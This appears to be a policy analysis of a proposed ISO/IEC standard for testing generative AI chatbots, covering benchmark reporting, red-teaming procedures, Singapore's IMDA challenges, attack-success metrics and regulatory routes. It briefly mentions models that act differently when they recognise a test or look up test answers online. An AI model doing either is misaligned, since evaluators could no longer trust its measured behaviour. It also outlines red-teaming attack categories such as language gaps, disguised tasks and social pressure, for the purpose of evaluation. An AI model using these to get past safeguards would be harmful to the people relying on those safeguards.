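NIST takes a similar approach in an evaluation programme it launched in July 2026. The programme tests models on data that developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme starts with models that process images as well as text, which are outside the scope of Part 8.

A model with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. NAAIMES advises testers to turn off access unless the test needs it and to search the records for signs of cheating.

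Keeping prompts secret makes a test harder to reproduce. The prompts from the multilingual exercise are publicly available with Moonshot, so anyone can repeat the tests, but any developer can also train on the prompts. Part 8 could reduce this conflict, but not remove it, by letting testers publish some prompts and share the rest only with other vetted testers. A public benchmark is still likely to become less reliable as it ages.

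### Official guidance and what a test report should contain

NIST and the international network have both written guidance on these problems. NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, for comment in January 2026. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March and described the practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends reporting standard errors or confidence intervals and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. The network was still citing the January draft when it completed its own document in July.

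The network's document builds on NIST's and is aimed at independent testers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agreement between the institutes should make evaluations more comparable. The advice is to start with a small trial, compare the results with published scores to detect faults, keep full records of the system's replies and the judge's verdicts, and validate AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample.

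But the document covers only existing automated tests, mainly of what a model can do. It leaves out red teaming, the design of new tests, the interpretation of results, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The shop's question about how often its chatbot gives unsafe answers arguably calls for this last kind of test, although most of the advice would still be useful. Part 8 is meant to include red teaming and interpretation, so it could fill two of these gaps. The network also hasn't settled which practices a tester with little money should put first, which matters to the small firms that might use Part 8.

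The two documents and the Canadian guide call for much of the same information. The table combines their advice with what the calculations above require.

| What the report should state | What it allows a reader to do |
|---|---|
| The definition of the property, with the scoring criteria | Check that two testers counted the same thing |
| The number of prompts, their source and how the tester chose them | Calculate sampling error and judge which uses the result applies to |
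| The system's version, provider, standing instructions and settings | Repeat the test or find a reason for different results |
| The number of runs, how the tester combined them, and any replies left out | Recalculate the score in another way |
| The result for each prompt, or totals by category if the prompts are secret | Compare two tests in detail |
| The evaluator's version and instructions, and its mistakes on a human-checked sample, with missed failures and false alarms counted separately | Correct the observed rate and see how uncertain the correction is |
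| The threshold and when the tester set it | See whether the tester chose it after knowing the score |
| The tester's relationship with the developer | Consider possible conflicts of interest |

Most of this is easy to report because the tester already has the information. The human-checked sample takes more work because somebody has to read the replies. If failures are rare, a random sample of 100 replies may contain only five unsafe ones, too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity well. The tester could include more of the replies that the judge flagged, but would have to report this so that readers could account for it.

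Part 8 could require all of these items. It could also require testers to use the same evaluator when they compare systems, and to keep the questions used for adjustments out of the final test. An auditor could check each requirement from the tester's records.

### Does the test represent real use?

A standard can do much less to ensure that the test set resembles real use. Suppose half of the shop's 400 prompts are ordinary customer questions and half are hostile. The chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1% of the ordinary prompts and 9% of the hostile ones, so 5% of its test answers are unsafe. If only 2% of real messages are hostile, about 1.2% of its answers to them will be unsafe. If troublemakers discover the chatbot and half of the messages become hostile, the rate will rise to 5%.

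The confidence interval accounts for the chance of picking unusually easy or hard prompts from the pool, but not for the possibility that the pool is unlike what customers write. Adding prompts from the same pool would narrow the interval without correcting any such mismatch.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than 100 experts, found that evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance, according to Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. One cause is that test environments differ too much from the settings where people use the systems. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

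Part 8 could require testers to explain why their prompts are suitable and to report results by category. The shop could then replace the tester's mixture of prompts with its own, as in the calculation above. But it would need to know what its customers write, and only the shop can supply that information. Before the launch, it could study past emails to its staff or try the chatbot with a small group of customers. After the launch, it could compare real messages with the test set and add the kinds of question the tester hadn't expected.

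## How does red teaming work, and can its results be standardised?

The proposal for Part 8, published by BSI, describes red teaming as "an adversarial and dynamic process" that relies on human or machine ingenuity. This is hard to reconcile with the promise of reproducible results, because testers find new failures by adapting to each of the model's replies, while reproducing a test normally means following the same steps.

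### An exercise from start to finish

Suppose the shop hires a testing firm to red team its chatbot before launch. They first define the harm. "Reveals personal data" is too vague, because testers could disagree about whether it covers a first name or an address the chatbot made up. They also define the threat, since a bored customer with ten minutes can do less than a fraudster with software that sends thousands of messages. The firm then sets goals, such as obtaining another customer's address or the staff discount code.

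IMDA calls this targeted red teaming in the Starter Kit, and recommends open-ended red teaming for risks nobody has thought of. An open-ended exercise may produce the most surprising findings, but without a list of goals there is no obvious way to calculate the testers' success rate.

The shop and the firm next decide who will test, for how long and with what access. A tester who sees only the chat window has the same access as a customer. If she can also read the chatbot's standing instructions and filter records, she will probably find more faults per hour, but her success is weaker evidence of what an outsider could do. The shop and the firm also agree on the number of attempts, the use of software and when to stop.

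The tester then starts probing. The test is safest if the shop has planted fictitious customer records for her to find, because a successful attack then exposes no real customers. They also make success easy to judge, because she can check whether an address she obtains matches one of them. Judging a harm such as bias requires a written criterion and a person or model to apply it.

The tester should keep every conversation, including the failed attempts, along with the chatbot's version and settings. Without the failed attempts, nobody can calculate how often an attack works.

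The shop then repairs the fault and the firm tests again. If an attack prompt works 30% of the time, a developer who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may dismiss the report as a mistake. After the repair, nine replays without a failure would be good evidence that the chatbot has changed, since an unrepaired one would pass all nine only 4% of the time. But the developer may have blocked only that wording, so the tester should also attack the same weakness in new ways.

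### Kinds of attack

In IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), on a Singaporean exercise held that January, attacks fall into four groups:

- **Language gaps:** asking in a language in which the safeguards are weaker.
- **Unusual text:** changing the form of a request or answer so that a filter doesn't recognise it.
- **Social pressure:** appealing to authority, politeness or local custom.
- **Disguised tasks:** presenting a forbidden request as legitimate work.

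Testers can combine these methods or spread an attack over several messages that each look harmless. Benchmarks are less suited to finding such attacks because they usually consist of single questions.

### Experts, the public and software

Red teamers work in several kinds of organisation. The interview study *Organization Matters* (2025) included six people at technology companies, five university researchers, two people at independent red-teaming firms and two on government projects. Their skills matter as much as their employers. A security specialist knows how to get past a filter, while a doctor can tell whether the resulting medical advice is dangerous.

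Testers may also judge the same reply differently. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites a finding that people from the group targeted by a stereotype rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. Two teams could therefore provoke identical replies and report different numbers of failures. Red teaming can also be distressing, so IMDA advises organisations to limit testers' exposure and provide support.

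Anyone who reuses a red team's test material elsewhere also inherits that team's choices about what to include. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a practitioner described building a collection of test material about stigmas. His team kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the US.

Members of the public make the pool of testers larger and more varied, but organisers can't easily control their skill or effort. Singapore's 2024 challenge included a 12-day online round with 308 participants, who produced about six confirmed examples of bias each. The 54 specialists who came to Singapore averaged about 25 each in half a day. The difference may reflect effort as much as skill, since online participants could log in whenever they liked. The organisers also vetted access to the online round, so it wasn't fully open to the public.

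In automated red teaming, a language model writes an attack, scores the target's reply and uses the score to write a better attack. PRISM Eval tested Changi Airport's chatbot this way during Singapore's 2025 pilot, covering six categories of harm, such as hate, illegal activities and manipulation. Software can make far more attempts than a person, and another tester can rerun it with the same settings. But what it finds depends partly on the attack methods its designers supplied.

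Scoring errors also build up over many attempts. Suppose the scoring model wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, independently each time, and the software makes 100 attempts at each goal. It will then report success on about 63% of the goals, even if the chatbot never fails. A person should therefore check the reported successes.

### Singapore's 2024 challenge

IMDA and Humane Intelligence followed most of the steps above when they searched for cultural bias in late 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), the 54 specialists first held online workshops to decide which stereotypes mattered most in their countries. For example, Indian participants added caste to the list, and South Koreans added physical appearance.

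The specialists then tested four models under code names, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The organisers told them to act like ordinary users rather than attackers. When a tester thought a reply was biased, she flagged it and gave a reason, and a trained annotator accepted or rejected the flag.

| Round | Replies flagged | Flags accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
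| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

IMDA calls these shares success rates, but each is the share of flagged replies that were accepted, not the share of all prompts that produced bias. A tester who tried 100 prompts, flagged two replies and had both accepted would have a rate of 100%. In one passage of the report, IMDA describes such a figure as a share of "all prompts", which would mean that bias was far more common.

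The gap between English and the regional languages is also hard to interpret. IMDA staff and associates judged the in-person English replies, while annotators from each country judged the replies in that country's regional language. The models may have been more biased in the regional languages, or the national annotators may have recognised more of the bias or applied a lower threshold for calling a reply biased.

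Gender bias was the most common bias, with 26% of the confirmed in-person examples, but testers also flagged it most often, in 26% of all flags. The result could therefore reflect where testers looked as much as how the models behaved. Similarly, 86% of the confirmed examples took only one prompt, but testers earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and only one point if they needed three. IMDA chose this scoring because it wanted short examples for future benchmarks.

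IMDA acknowledges the challenge was not an "apple-to-apple comparison", since testers gave each model different prompts. It also found annotation the hardest part of the project. Some prompts made a model choose between two groups, and the model may simply have picked the first one named. The challenge was a good way to collect examples that Western test sets would miss, but it can't show which model was most biased.

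### The 2026 follow-up

In IMDA's second challenge, in January 2026, more than 80 testers from 14 countries tested for data leakage. Each of seven simulated applications contained a secret piece of text called a flag, and a tester succeeded by obtaining and submitting it, so annotators didn't have to decide what counted as a success. This method works well for secrets but not for bias, which can't be reduced to a fixed piece of text.

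The testers spent half of the three hours on English versions of the applications and half on versions in a regional language. This time, IMDA calculated the success rates from all attempts.

| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Language gaps | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual text | 22% | 53% |
| Social pressure | 38% | 26% |
| Disguised tasks | 46% | 47% |

GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reported that the applications were "far more secure" in English. The figures support this for unusual text and, to a lesser extent, language gaps. There was almost no difference for disguised tasks, and social pressure worked better in English. The regional figures are averages across countries, each of which used one of two underlying models, and testers wrote their own prompts.

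Red-teaming results depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. In its final report, IMDA says a tester needed 58 attempts to extract data in English but only one in Khmer, using the same prompt. IMDA's first summary, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), instead lists 58 "techniques" in English and shows a different prompt for each language. If the prompts differed, the tester's choice of words could explain part of the gap.

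The challenge gave clearer evidence that testers differ. Everyone found at least one flag in each language, but only six people found all seven in both, although the organisers had designed the challenges to be solved. A company that hired one of the others for the same short time could have wrongly concluded that at least one application was secure.

The results can't show whether chatbots became safer between the two challenges, because the first measured bias as a share of flagged replies and the second measured data leakage as a share of attempts. At least three of the 2026 applications could also make purchases, run code or fetch web pages, so the exercise went beyond the text-to-text systems that Part 8 clearly covers.

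### One exercise, three success rates

An attack success rate can be a share of attempts, goals or flagged replies. Suppose the shop's testers pursue 20 goals and make 200 attempts. They flag 12 replies, and a reviewer confirms nine, which together achieve six of the goals. The success rate is 4.5% of attempts, 30% of goals or 75% of flagged replies. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "30%" might think that nearly one attempt in three works.

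Research papers usually report the share of attack goals achieved at least once, which rises with the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, an attack with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100, by the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A company that stops after 10 attempts will therefore make its chatbot look much safer than a company that continues to 100 will, even if the chatbots are identical.

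The average success rate isn't enough to predict this growth, because some goals may be harder than others. Suppose half the goals have a 4% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 2%, but the testers can never reach more than half the goals.

| Attempts at each goal | Every goal has a 2% chance | Half have 4%, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
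| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |

The two chatbots look almost the same after 10 attempts, but the first looks much worse after 100. The calculation is only a rough guide for a human tester, because she learns from each reply and so her attempts aren't independent.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found the same kind of effect in real tests. They compared two automated attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One attack had a lower success rate after a single attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. A ranking based on one attempt would therefore have been wrong for an attacker who tried fifteen times.

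Their method estimates how the chance of success varies between goals and uses this to predict the result of many attempts. For a large number of attempts, *N*, the predicted share of goals reached is:

1 − *c* × *N*^(−α)

Here *c* and α are estimated from a smaller test. A low α means that many goals are very hard to reach, so extra attempts raise the success rate slowly. If α is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of goals not yet reached. Using 100 attempts per goal, the researchers predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. This could make testing cheaper, but the estimate applies only to the goals, attack, system and evaluator used in the smaller test.

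### Published comparisons that mislead

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. For each goal, the new attack had 392 replies from which the best could be chosen, while the older one had a single final reply. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The paper likens this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

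An unaltered request can appear almost as effective as a specialised attack if it is repeated enough times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 times each, using a setting that made its replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a successful attack. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had scored 88%, though with a different evaluator. A fair comparison should therefore give the unaltered request as many attempts as the attack.

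Some of those 160 requests weren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests on political activities. Seven were borderline and two were acceptable. A high success rate on such requests may show only that a model answers reasonable questions.

The measured success rate also depends on how repeated attempts are combined. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers counting a goal as reached only if every attempt succeeds, rather than at least one. If an attack works half the time, ten attempts give a success rate of 99.9% under the "at least one" rule and 0.1% under the "every attempt" rule. The "at least one" rule suits cases such as a leak, where a single success can do harm. The "every attempt" rule measures how reliably an attack works.

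The choice of evaluator can change the result even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small models. An attack using less common languages was scored as successful in 96% of cases when the evaluator only looked for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when a language model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing. One of the three models often just translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor a useful answer.

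In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues changed the limits on two attacks to allow each at most five replies per goal. The attack that had led by 64% to 32% now trailed by 16% to 66%. The change also gave that attack fewer starting points, so the number of replies alone may not explain the reversal. The researchers didn't repeat the whole experiment and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

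Red-teaming papers often don't define harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 of them and found that 23 gave no definition and only five developed their own. They then applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 replies from two models. The attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two evaluators disagreed about which model was weaker. Human labels showed little difference between the models, although they came from one person.

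Part of the disagreement is about whether an attack succeeds whenever the model obeys or only when its answer could do harm. A model asked for fake news might write an absurd story that nobody would believe. An evaluator who checks only whether the model refused would count this as a successful attack, while one who checks for plausible harm would not. Both criteria can be useful, but their results don't belong in the same ranking.

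The models in these experiments were mostly small and are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to the risks of current chatbots. The measurement problems, however, apply to newer models too.

### What a standard could fix

A standard could make success rates comparable by fixing the goals, the number of attempts, the evaluator and the version of the attacking software. The test would then be close to a benchmark, and developers could prepare for it as they can for other benchmarks. A system that had resisted all the old attacks might still be vulnerable to a new one.

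For human testers, it makes more sense to standardise the procedure and the records. A second team could then replay successful attacks to confirm them, and run a new search with the same goals, time and access. If the second team found different failures, that would suggest one search was not enough, not that the first team had done poor work.

Whatever the method, four things have to appear beside a success rate:

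| What to report | Details | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The limit and the number used for each goal, what counts as one attempt, and when testers stop | More attempts usually mean more successes |
| Goals | The full list, or a description if it is secret, and who chose it | Easy or harmless goals inflate the rate |
| Success criterion | The definition of harm, the evaluator, and the rule for combining attempts | The same replies can give different rates |
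| Tester access | What testers could see and change, with their skills, tools and time | A customer and an insider face different obstacles |

For the shop's chatbot, "attack success rate: 15%" would be almost useless. An invented report with the missing details might read:

> Two security specialists, using only the chat window, spent 16 hours on 20 goals, with up to 30 messages per goal. A goal was reached if the chatbot disclosed a planted record word for word. They reached three goals, after 4, 11 and 27 messages.

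A reader can now see that the rate would have been 5% with a limit of 10 messages, that the testers didn't look for bias or dangerous advice, and that a tester with access to the chatbot's instructions might have done better.

### What does red teaming prove?

Red teaming can reassure people without proving that a system is safe. A company could choose narrow goals, hire inexperienced testers for an afternoon and truthfully announce that they had found no serious problems. That result would reflect the limited testing more than the system's safety. IMDA itself warns developers not to treat a single refusal as evidence of security.

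Statistics can't turn such a result into a guarantee, because a red team's attempts aren't a random sample of future attacks and an attacker may know a method the team doesn't. Longer tests by more skilled people give better evidence, but no exercise can show that every attack will fail.

Red teaming can reveal problems that need fixing without proving that a system is safe. Chouldechova and colleagues accept its value as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure is possible without measuring how common it is. One example is the Thai bank's staff chatbot in Singapore's sandbox, which was supposed to explain employee benefits. When testers asked in Thai about the stock market, it named particular securities in what could pass for investment advice, an IMDA official told GovInsider.

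Red teaming works best alongside benchmarks. Once a red team finds a failure, the developer can add it to a benchmark and check every new version for it. The red team can then spend its time on attacks nobody has tried.

If the shop wants more confidence in a report of "no failures found", it could also test the testers. It could give the firm a second copy of its chatbot with a planted weakness, without saying which copy was which. If the testers missed the planted weakness, their report would be weak evidence that the real chatbot had none. If they found it, the report would be more convincing, at least for weaknesses of that kind.

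## Would anyone have to follow it, and what competes with it?

ISO and IEC documents are voluntary. Neither organisation can inspect a company or fine it for ignoring a standard, and a "requirement" in a Technical Specification binds only those who claim to follow the document. A document can become binding in practice when someone with power over a company, such as a government or a customer, demands that the company follow it. This can happen in five main ways, and there was no public sign of any of them for Part 8 by early December 2026.

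| Route | What gives the document force | Can a Technical Specification qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| National adoption | A country republishes it as its own, which makes it easier to cite but still not compulsory | Yes |
| Contracts and procurement | A buyer writes it into an agreement | Yes |
| Certification and accreditation | Customers or regulators insist on a certificate | Yes, if an assessor can check its requirements |
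| Reference in law | A law or regulator cites it | In some countries, but not as a harmonised standard in the EU |
| Trade rules | Governments have to base some regulations on international standards | Arguably |

The lack of any sign is unsurprising, because nobody can adopt or cite a text that doesn't exist yet.

### From a voluntary document to an obligation

National adoption is mostly a formality. Britain publishes ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard on managing AI, as BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, according to BSI's *Businesses 'sleepwalking' into AI governance crisis as confidence outpaces preparedness*, but British companies are still free to ignore it. DIN lists Part 8 only under its ISO/IEC number and shows no plans for a German or European number.

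Contracts are probably the quickest route. The shop could refuse to pay its supplier until somebody had tested the chatbot under Part 8, and a health ministry could set the same condition in a tender. The contract would have to add some details, because the proposal rules out a minimum number of prompts and doesn't mention pass marks. An invented clause might read:

> The supplier shall have the chatbot tested in accordance with ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, using at least 400 privacy prompts, and shall give the buyer the full report. No reply may contain another customer's personal data.

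Here Part 8 supplies the method, and the buyer supplies the numbers.

No law required makers of car parts to follow ISO/TS 16949, a 1999 Technical Specification for quality management, but large car manufacturers demanded certificates from their suppliers, and tens of thousands of sites obtained one. In that case, a few powerful buyers had agreed on what they wanted, whereas chatbot buyers range from banks to shoe shops and have no similar group to speak for them.

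Certification means that an outside body confirms that an organisation or product meets set requirements. Accreditation means that another body confirms that a certifier or laboratory is competent. Part 8 seems better suited to accrediting laboratories than to certifying chatbots, because it is about how to test. Unless a certifier added a pass mark, a company could truthfully advertise a chatbot as "tested to ISO/IEC 42119-8" even if the chatbot had done poorly.

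Laws can also refer to standards. The cover of the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) carries a routine notice to reviewers that national regulations may one day refer to such documents. Part 2 is a Technical Specification like Part 8, so regulations can in principle refer to this type of document. However, the Estonian catalogue entry for Part 2 lists no related directives or regulations.

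California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, so a developer could cite Part 8. However, the law is about catastrophic risks, and Part 8 is mostly about more ordinary failures. How California implements the law will affect AI governance in other countries, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026). California and dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits, News From The States reported in October in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Auditors would then need a method, and lawmakers might prefer citing an existing one to writing their own.

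The last route is trade law. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. A country that required its own chatbot test might have to explain why it hadn't used Part 8.

This argument has two weaknesses. The agreement covers goods, but a chatbot on a website is probably a service, and the trade rules on standards for services are looser. The agreement also doesn't specify which types of ISO document count as international standards, so a government could argue that a Technical Specification doesn't count because only the committee's own members vote on it.

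### Could Part 8 help a company comply with the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act sets obligations for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to work out the technical details. Once the Commission cites one of the resulting standards in the EU's Official Journal, authorities assume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A company can use another method, but then it has to show that its method meets those requirements.

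An ISO/IEC Technical Specification can't have this effect, because only a European standard written at the Commission's request can. *EN 18286*, a presentation for BSI (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), lists the main standards in preparation, which cover quality management, risk management, data governance, logging and human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity. Part 8 is not on the list.

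Part 8 could still help providers meet EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, which expects them to verify and validate each AI system. A provider could use Part 8 to test a system that writes text and put the report in its technical file. For some products, that file is examined by an outside assessor called a notified body, which may ask for more tests or, if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, run its own. A recognised test method would be useful to both the provider and the notified body.

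A good result under Part 8 wouldn't prove that a system complied with the EU AI Act. Naderi and colleagues point out that EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. Part 8 takes its definition of quality from ISO/IEC 25059, which wasn't written for the Act. A recruitment chatbot could give accurate and polite answers while its provider kept none of the records the Act requires.

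The EU has postponed its high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Part 8's apparent limit date is September 2027, so companies in the first group would have less than three months to use it before their obligations begin. The European standards are also late. EN 18286 had not been published by July 2026, though BSI now describes a British edition dated 2026.

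The Act as adopted in 2024 lets most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education assess themselves. One BSI slide exaggerates the demand for outside testing by stating that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment, which is a service BSI sells. The shop's returns chatbot wouldn't normally count as high-risk, and the shop's main duty under the Act would be to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine.

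### Certifying a company or testing a chatbot

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known AI standard to which a company can be certified. It covers the management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. A test under Part 8 would examine the generative AI itself, and EN 18286 falls between the two.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 | A test under Part 8 |
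|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's management of AI | A provider's processes for a defined set of AI systems | The output of one system |
| Typical evidence | Policies, responsibilities, internal reviews | Requirements, technical files and incident reports for each system | Prompts, replies and verdicts |
| Meaning of a good result | The organisation manages AI responsibly | The provider manages each system to meet EU law | The system did well in this test |

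Suppose the shop's supplier is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor has checked that the supplier assesses risks, has a procedure for testing its products and has put somebody in charge of complaints, but probably hasn't tested the shop's chatbot with 400 prompts. The chatbot could still reveal addresses even if the supplier followed a sensible procedure, and a firm with no procedures could happen to deliver a good one.

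The certificate gives some indication of how the supplier will handle the next version, while a test result applies only to the version tested. The shop would ideally ask for both. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on verification and validation, and a Part 8 report could serve as evidence that the supplier had carried them out.

MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium, argues that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risk is within acceptable limits. This is fair, although MLCommons is promoting a programme to fill that gap. Part 8 would fill it only partly, because it would describe how to measure but wouldn't set the limits.

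Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 also has an established system for checking the certifiers. The American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies have accredited BSI, for instance, according to its *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*. Firms that test chatbots have had no comparable system, so customers have had little way to tell good testers from bad ones.

### Singapore's accreditation of testers

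Singapore began to fill that gap without waiting for Part 8. On 18 May 2026, Josephine Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP), run by the AI Verify Foundation. According to EDB (2026), the foundation reasoned that businesses had trouble finding capable AI testing firms because there was no clear definition of a qualified one.

By mid-October the AI Verify Foundation had accredited Resaro, Vulcan, AIDX Tech, PwC Singapore and Knovel Engineering, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). AIDX, Resaro and Vulcan had already tested applications in IMDA's earlier programmes. All five were among the six firms that the foundation had named in May as interested. The foundation hasn't explained why the sixth, Asenion, is missing, but it may not have applied in time.

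AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria for accrediting testing firms. The foundation checks a firm's claimed testing services against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. It also considers the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and whether it can do what it advertises. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm has to apply for renewal. It covers only particular competencies, so an accredited firm isn't necessarily qualified to test every type of AI system.

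Firms must also show a commitment to business activity in Singapore, which has little to do with skill. This criterion makes sense for a programme that aims to build a local industry, but it could exclude an excellent foreign tester and would look out of place in an international scheme.

The foundation states that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification" that AI systems are completely safe. It warns buyers that an assessment covers a defined set of risks at one point in time. The assessment doesn't cover new risks, later updates, differences in how a company deploys the system, or problems caused by connecting it to other companies' software. Suppose an accredited firm tests the shop's chatbot in January and the shop connects it to a courier's tracking system in March. If the chatbot then starts revealing delivery addresses, the January report doesn't cover that problem, and the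 shop is responsible.

The foundation also has several roles that can conflict. Its parent, IMDA, wrote the guidance the foundation uses to judge the firms, and the foundation may introduce accredited firms to customers. It also wants the industry to grow, which could make it reluctant to reject a weak applicant or withdraw an accreditation. If it published the reasons for its decisions and the number of refusals, outsiders could judge how strict it is.

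### Part 8 as the programme's reference text

The foundation has not announced plans to use Part 8 in AI TAP, but the rules would allow it. The Starter Kit is only an example of the guidelines the foundation may use, and renewals are to reflect changes in the programme's standards. The first accreditations expire around October 2027. Even if Part 8 came out by its apparent limit date the month before, firms would need time to adapt, so 2028 is a more realistic date for the programme to start using it.

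Replacing the kit entirely would be a mistake, because it suggests how many prompts to run and Part 8 probably won't be that specific. An assessor can use those numbers to question a firm that ran only ten prompts. The foundation could take the obligations, such as what to document, from Part 8 and keep the kit as advice on meeting them. The foundation would still need other guidance for agents and for systems that work with images or sound.

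The main benefit would be recognition abroad. Gan (2026), in *Speech By Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong*, described the aspiration as "Tested once; accepted in many places". Gan said that Singapore had signed an agreement on early AI standards work with the national standards bodies of Australia, Britain, Canada and South Korea. The agreement covers testing and certification and includes cross-border pilots. A separate agreement with Vietnam and Indonesia is about building expertise. A Canadian buyer would probably accept a Singaporean test report more readily if it were based on an ISO/IEC document than if it were based on IMDA's own guidance.

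These agreements do not yet oblige anyone to accept a foreign test. Mutual recognition requires each country to trust the other's testers as well as the written method. The cross-border pilots could help build that trust if laboratories in two countries tested the same chatbot separately and published how far their results differed.

### Commercial alternatives

MLCommons has announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The consortium plans to offer benchmarking as a service, using private questions. Developers could run practice tests while adjusting a model, then an official test to get a verified result. MLCommons would condense the results into a risk label for non-specialists and adapt the benchmarks for particular regions, languages and industries.

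This would give buyers scores from the same questions and the same scoring method, which Part 8 isn't designed to provide. The shop could quickly compare two models by their labels. But a general benchmark can't include the shop's own returns policy, and a simple label could hide that a model did well in English and badly in Malay. Some of the backers also develop the kind of models the programme would grade. MLCommons could reduce concern about this by publishing who sets the thresholds for each label.

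In October 2026, BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026). Its language-model service is for companies that have adapted a model for their own use, as the shop has. BSI promises independent tests against "defined, measurable criteria" but doesn't name a published test standard, so a customer would need to see the criteria to compare BSI's result with another firm's. BSI also offers certification of AI agents under a scheme called AIUC.

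BSI is also Britain's national body in ISO, so it helps write standards and votes on them, and it sells assessments against some of them. It could adopt Part 8 as the method for its language-model service, becoming an early user of the standard instead of a competitor. It also has a commercial reason to prefer requirements for outside testing, though other national bodies have to agree before any such requirement is included.

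### The frontier companies' own standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself, and expected AI companies to provide most of the money.

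Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would set standards for testing before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were unclear.

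The companies originally wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The organisers were still debating whether the body should run tests itself, which might duplicate the work of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They didn't expect to cover Meta or many developers of open models in the first round.

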